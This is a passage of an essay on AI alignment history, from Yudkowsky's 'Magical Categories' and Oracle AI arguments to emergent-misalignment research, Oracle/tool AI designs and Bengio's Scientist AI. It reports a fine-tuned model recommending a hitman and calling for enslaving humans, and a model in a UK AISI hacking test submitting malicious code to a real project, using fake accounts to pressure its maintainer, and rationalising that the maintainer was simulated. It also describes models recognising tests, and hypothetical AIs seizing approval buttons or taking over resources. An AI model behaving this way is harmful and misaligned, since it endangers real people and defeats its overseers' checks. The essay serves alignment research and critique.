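People had to argue about it, and many never agreed. An AI might still learn how people argue about such cases, but it would have to learn that from something other than pictures.

The essay ends by arguing that smiles would be the wrong goal even if the AI's concept of them were perfect. Suppose Hibbard gave an AI a concept that covered exactly the facial expressions he would call smiles. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, Yudkowsky writes, it would tear off people's faces, fix them in permanent smiles and begin making copies. One commenter added that an AI that understood its situation would care little about the few smiles it got early on, and would please its programmers mainly to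 keep them from interfering.

Another reader thought the smiley-faces were a silly example and suggested an AI that puts a drug in the water supply to make everyone profoundly content. This example works better against Hibbard's later ideas because it involves real people whose happiness might also be real.

### Deep abstractions and poisons

In a comment on *Magical Categories*, Shane Legg agreed that happy faces are too shallow a goal. But he thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence must be very good at forming them. He said it might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused smiling faces with happy people.

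Yudkowsky agreed that some categories are useful to any mind that wants to predict things, but he thought the categories we need for making decisions can have quite different boundaries. His example was poisons. If you sort substances by their own obvious properties, the poisons won't all end up in one group, because they are poisonous due to their effect on a complicated human body. Even so, a mind that doesn't care about us can learn which substances are poisons by testing its predictions in experiments.

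An AI can also test which actions make people say yes. But people say yes to cocaine and to arguments with flaws they haven't noticed, and an AI could reprogram them to say yes to anything. If the AI's only goal is to predict the answer, it has to treat all of these as causes of a yes. It has no reason to separate what is right from what people will call right unless its goals already depend on the difference.

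This is a good answer to Legg, because it explains how an AI could predict us perfectly and still not use our moral categories. It is less convincing for language models, which learn by predicting human writing. People write a great deal about drugs, lies and manipulation, and about why agreement obtained through them doesn't count, so a model that ignored this would predict that writing badly. But a model can't learn from human writing what people would conclude about questions they haven't yet thought through.

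Rob Bensinger of MIRI later argued in the same comments that even if every superintelligence understands human values, the AI that builds the first one may not. By the time an AI understands our values, it may be too late to change its goals.

### What GPT-4 changed

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gave sensible answers to ethical questions before any AI was superintelligent. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should therefore see the problem they described as easier than they had said.

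Barnett was writing about value specification, the problem of giving a machine a criterion that separates good outcomes from bad ones as we would. He distinguished this from getting an AI to understand our values, because an AI that understands them might lie about them or say nothing. To solve value specification, you need something you can consult that rates how good an outcome is from a description of it. Barnett thought GPT-4 was on its way to doing this about as well as an ordinary person. He considered that good enough, since Yudkowsky's examples often involve judgments anyone could make, such as whether a genie should get your mother out of a building by throwing her out.

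Barnett quoted a 2016 paper as evidence that MIRI had expected more difficulty. In it, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares had also described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom as a fairly realistic picture of AI in a 2017 talk. The broom floods a room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron.

According to Barnett, the three answered that they had always expected an AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2024 that a perfect judge of outcomes might simplify some approaches, but that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue what the judge approves of. If the judge is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett replied that evaluating an answer is usually easier than producing one, so human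 supervisors with good tools could stay in control.

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

Most of *Magical Categories* supports Barnett. Yudkowsky writes there that the real problem is "one of communication" rather than, as novices think, one of forcing an AI to do what we want. He argues that no training data can fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". The AI in his smiley-face example learned the wrong category from its teachers and pursued it faithfully. If machines can now learn the right category about as well as most people know it, the communication problem has become smaller. Some of it remains, since an ordinary person's judgment doesn't settle cases like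 Schiavo's.

The essay's ending gives some support to the other side, because the AI there has exactly the right concept of a smile and the result is still a disaster. But that AI cares about what its builder told it to care about, and the builder chose badly. The essay doesn't include Yudkowsky's later claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care about a chosen thing at all.

### Six thousand pieces of bad code

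An experiment first published in 2025 shows how much a model's inductive bias can add to what is in its training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming tasks, in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. It recommended a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%.

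The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This suggests that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the code.

The result bears on Yudkowsky's point about inductive bias. The 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms people", and the training moved the model some way toward the second. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites later work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broader change is easier for a model to learn. The original researchers hadn't predicted the broader change, which supports Yudkowsky's warning. Yet the model grouped insecure code with cruelty and bad advice, much as a person might, so at least part of our category "bad" seems to come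 naturally to it.

Yudkowsky was pleasantly surprised by the result. *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!* (Clark, 2025) quotes him as calling it "possibly" the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that all good things, even things like secure code, were getting tangled together in a "central preference vector". If so, training a model to be good in one way might make it good in others.

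He was later less enthusiastic. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of their 2025 book, he and Soares call the result a minor piece of good news. They doubt that the model's idea of goodness is close enough to actual goodness for a superintelligence to pursue safely. It might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus. They cite Llama 2, a language model that refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They also say that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept driving its behavior.

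Their first doubt is the old argument about unnatural categories, and a mistake about fish is only weak evidence for it. The experiment supports their second doubt. The retrained model could presumably still identify hiring a hitman as wrong, but 6,000 examples of bad code were enough to change what it recommended.

### An attack the model called harmful

More direct evidence about knowing and caring comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described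 in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed this case with simulated tools. They started just before the model submitted the code and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

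With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample, despite the evidence that this would hurt someone. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

This supports the reply to Barnett. The model could classify the attack correctly when somebody asked, so communication had largely succeeded, but its answer didn't control what it did. Its builders also couldn't have solved the problem by asking it before each action, because as it got further into the task, it more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer might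 easily have. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

They suggest that the model's training in good behavior may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they don't know enough about the training to be sure. If they are right, the model has the same problem as the tank network, which did well on the researchers' photos and badly on the Pentagon's.

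Other models had similar problems. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, although it usually stated that its tools were returning made-up results. Three other Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1% or fewer. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of samples. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognizing the test.

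## Would an AI that only answers questions be safe?

*Dreams of Friendliness* replays the usual conversation about Oracle AI, a proposal Yudkowsky had often heard for a machine that only answers questions. The idea might appeal to someone who has lost hope of teaching a machine what we value. People would decide what to do with the answers, so the machine's own values would seem not to matter.

Yudkowsky first argues that an Oracle needs goals to think. Nearly every possible string of text is a wrong answer to a given question, so finding a right answer that no human has found takes a very strong optimization process. The Oracle has to choose what to learn, which methods to try and how to improve its own code. He thinks people overlook this because answering feels effortless. If somebody asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything. But you had to turn your head,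 which you learned to do as an infant, and look at a watch you had bought.

If an Oracle has the goal of answering questions, anything that helps it answer is useful to it. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* describes an extreme case in which the Oracle realizes it could answer more accurately by turning all the matter around it into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. In Yudkowsky's version, the Oracle fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions.

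Even an Oracle that only answers questions changes the world, because people act on its answers. Yudkowsky asks whether it thinks about those consequences and cares about them as we do, enough to warn us if we would lose something of value. If it does, its builders have already done the work they hoped to avoid. He adds that people could ask the Oracle to write the code for an AI that always does the right thing. Building an Oracle able to do this correctly would be no easier than solving Friendly AI, because a correct answer would be a solution.

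That last step is doubtful, because an Oracle might learn what people mean by "the right thing" from their writing, as language models largely have, and write the code without sharing our values. Its builders would then only have to get it to truthfully answer the question they meant to ask. That may still be hard, since they would have to trust code they couldn't check, and Yudkowsky says that what the programmers meant is itself a category that depends on values.

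Nick Bostrom was more interested in Oracles. In *Re: Passive AI* (2005), a mailing-list email, he wrote that an Oracle's goal seemed easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would want it on reflection. He suggested that the Oracle's goal could be something like finding the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using certain circuits and information sources, and printing it on ten pages. If somebody could also find safe rules against turning the universe into computers, people could ask the Oracle for cancer drugs or for advice on building a more ambitious AI. Bostrom said he had no settled opinion. According to LessWrong's summary, a later paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that Oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act.

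Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't disagree with Bostrom lightly, so every year or so he reconsidered how much safety an Oracle would add. He did not rule out building one. The best version he could imagine was a Friendly Oracle, which understands what "should" means, checks the distant effects of its answers and can refuse to give them. But anyone able to build that could also build a Friendly AI that acts, and he wasn't sure how much safer the Oracle would be.

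### A goal of having no effects

In the essay's dialogue, somebody then proposes giving the Oracle the goal of affecting the world only through its answers, with infinite negative utility for any other effect. Yudkowsky replies that thinking is physical. A spinning hard drive pulls on everything around it by gravity, and might move objects outside the room by the width of a neutron. Small disturbances like this can grow, like the butterfly's wingbeat that causes a hurricane, so the Oracle can't avoid forbidden effects.

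The goal would fail even if forbidden effects were merely possible. Suppose an action has probability p of causing one, and is otherwise worth u. Its expected utility is

p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × u = −∞

for any p above zero. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance of a forbidden effect scores −∞, and so does an action that is certain to flatten a city. Doing nothing scores −∞ as well, since the computer is still there and still running. The goal no longer ranks any action above any other. Yudkowsky admits that he picked a silly proposal, but says he had heard people make it, as if infinity were an exclamation mark at the end of an order.

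A builder could instead tell the Oracle to make p as small as possible, and to consider the quality of its answers only when two actions tie on p. This ranks the actions, but a longer calculation would usually carry slightly more risk than a shorter one, so the Oracle would tend to give whichever answer took the least computing, however bad it was.

Later researchers tried a finite penalty, so that the AI maximizes

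task value − λ × distance.

The distance measures how far the AI has moved the world from a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts. Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau, Shane Legg and colleagues proposed one such distance in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Its simplest form is the share of all possible situations that the AI could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

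A room has a door that is open or closed and a vase that is whole or broken, which makes four possible situations. If the AI does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it opens the door, it can close it again, so the distance is 0. If it breaks the vase, it loses the two situations in which the vase is whole, so the distance is 2/4 = 1/2. If going straight through the vase would add 1 to the value of the task, the AI will go around it as long as λ/2 is more than 1, so λ must be more than 2.

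Although nobody had to tell this AI that vases matter, its penalty depends on someone's choice to describe the room by its door and its vase. If the description included the exact position of every speck of dust, the AI could hardly cross the floor without a penalty. It would receive no penalty for breaking the vase if the description left the vase out.

An Oracle makes the choice harder because people want its answers to have effects, and many of those effects are irreversible. A patient can't unlearn a diagnosis, nor can a terrorist unlearn how to make a pathogen. If the distance ignores what people learn, the Oracle can tell the terrorist. If it penalizes all learning, the Oracle has a reason not to tell the patient. To treat the two cases differently, the builder must decide which effects matter, which the no-effects goal was supposed to make unnecessary.

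### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In one part, also published separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accuses the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Tools and agents can both use their data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only reports it, with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could build very powerful AI this way, since nearly all existing software could run as a tool. Such a system would have no reason to trick anyone, because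 it wouldn't be trying to get its advice adopted. If it needed more data, it could suggest collecting some and wait for permission.

He quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an Oracle needs goals and calls it vague, because it doesn't explain why a powerful optimization process couldn't run as a tool. This criticism is fair, because a system can search extensively for an answer without trying to change anything outside itself. Google Maps, for example, searches a huge number of routes for a good one, but it doesn't try to reduce traffic.

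Yudkowsky replied that year that an AI able to plan in any domain would be much more complex than Google Maps. People needed decades of mathematics and new programs to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. An AI that did better would also have to do original research and write its own programs. It would then have to explain its plans to people. The only way to justify a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue was to produce a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an Oracle says that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check.

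Builders might therefore tell the AI to choose reports that give users accurate beliefs, but then it would be optimizing its effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

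The example is a serious problem for a tool that chooses its words for the effects they will have, though not for one that prints the output of a fixed calculation. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning Oracle might be the right design. But he denied that it was so obvious a solution that his institute had been negligent not to discuss it.

In *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, separated Oracles that have goals from systems that merely calculate outputs, which he didn't count as AIs. According to LessWrong's summary, he thought an Oracle with goals would be safe only if it had a full specification of human values, because a clever enough agent could change the world a great deal just by answering questions.

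Muehlhauser divided systems without goals into three types. An Advisor works out what we ought to do, so it also needs our values. A Question-Answerer responds to a particular question, but it can be hard to tell apart from an Advisor. A Predictor uses data to give probabilities for future data, though its predictions may influence the people who read them.

### From answering to acting

Language models began as something close to Muehlhauser's Predictors. Developers trained them to predict text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. Karnofsky was right that software could become very capable in this form. Models could answer questions on almost every subject before they could do much on their own. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any powerful question-answerer must already be pursuing goals in the world.

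But companies then gave the models tools and trained them to carry out tasks. In January 2025 OpenAI gave subscribers paying $200 a month access to Operator, an agent that used a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. That July, OpenAI released its successor, ChatGPT agent, to subscribers paying $20 a month.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers had expected something like this in 2008. One commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* said that an AI that only gives advice is slow because it has to wait for people, so its builders could be overrun by somebody else's army of robots. Legg thought that people using a passive prediction machine might realize that it would predict better if it collected its own data.

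A system administrator made a more ordinary version of the point in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote programs to answer questions, and once a program answered reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned from many errors how to do this safely, but the results still surprised him.

Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he argued that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore research on Friendly AI, so security measures would be needed to stop them. He seems to have been imagining somebody releasing a very powerful agent to try to take control. Companies have instead moved from tools to agents by adding one convenient feature at a time, and customers pay for the resulting products.

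### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a group led by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio proposed going back to prediction. Their design, called "Scientist AI", has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. The group thinks dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to act on the world and goals, so their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the output to probabilities and tries to prevent goals from forming. It also treats a company's statement that its product is safe as evidence about what the company said, and estimates separately whether the product is safe.

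In a comment on *Dreams of Friendliness*, Legg had suggested a simpler predictor. His machine would take in data, update an enormous probability distribution and halt. He called it "a really fancy version of GZIP", the file compression program. Yudkowsky asked whether it could infer Newton's laws, and said he wouldn't consider it an Oracle if it couldn't. A stronger machine might have to search arbitrary programs for ones that predict its data well, and the best of them could contain an unfriendly AI.

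Legg agreed that running arbitrary programs could be a problem, but said he had something more limited in mind. According to Arbital's *Oracle*, the difficulty with very limited systems is that, while we might be able to build one that safely tells us whether a theorem has a proof, nobody can see how to save the world with it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that a powerful predictor is unlikely to develop hidden goals. They would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what its predictions bring about. If researchers later see what a prediction led to, they can add this to the data for a future model, but the current model doesn't learn from it. The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly rating the parts of a dangerous plan as safe. Under stated assumptions,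 they prove that

probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. That share is measured before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase it. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

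R alone is a counting argument, this time for safety, and it needs C because training doesn't pick predictors at random. The researchers argue that C should be small because training doesn't reward a predictor for its effects on the world. That is plausible, but the design is unfinished, since they say what preparing the data must achieve but don't yet give an algorithm for it.

Even for a predictor without goals, a question can have more than one accurate answer. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 5% if the predictor publishes 5%, because customers stay calm, and 95% if it publishes 95%, because they rush to withdraw their money. Both predictions would be correct. In the 2025 proposal, the AI avoids this by predicting what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. In the 2026 version, a separate program chooses between such predictions, using explicit rules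 that people can check.

Those rules have to define which outcomes are better. People also have to specify the harms for the safety check in the 2026 design, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would make one of those harms too much more likely. So if the design works, it counters Yudkowsky's claim that an Oracle must have goals that could turn it against us, but people still have to decide which consequences matter. They could at least read the rules and argue about them, which is hard to do with values encoded in a neural network.

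*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Scientist AI an architectural bet that growing capability can go into explaining the world rather than acting on it. Bengio's group also wants to use Scientist AI to check the actions of other companies' agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that Scientist AI couldn't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI, and that if the two were equally capable, there would be little reason to use the other AI. But the other AI would still be useful for carrying out the tasks that Scientist AI only checks. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favorable to Scientist AI but recommends adding partly independent controls.

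Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having another program carry out each answer. They suggest using a second Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties. The 2026 proof doesn't cover agents built this way.
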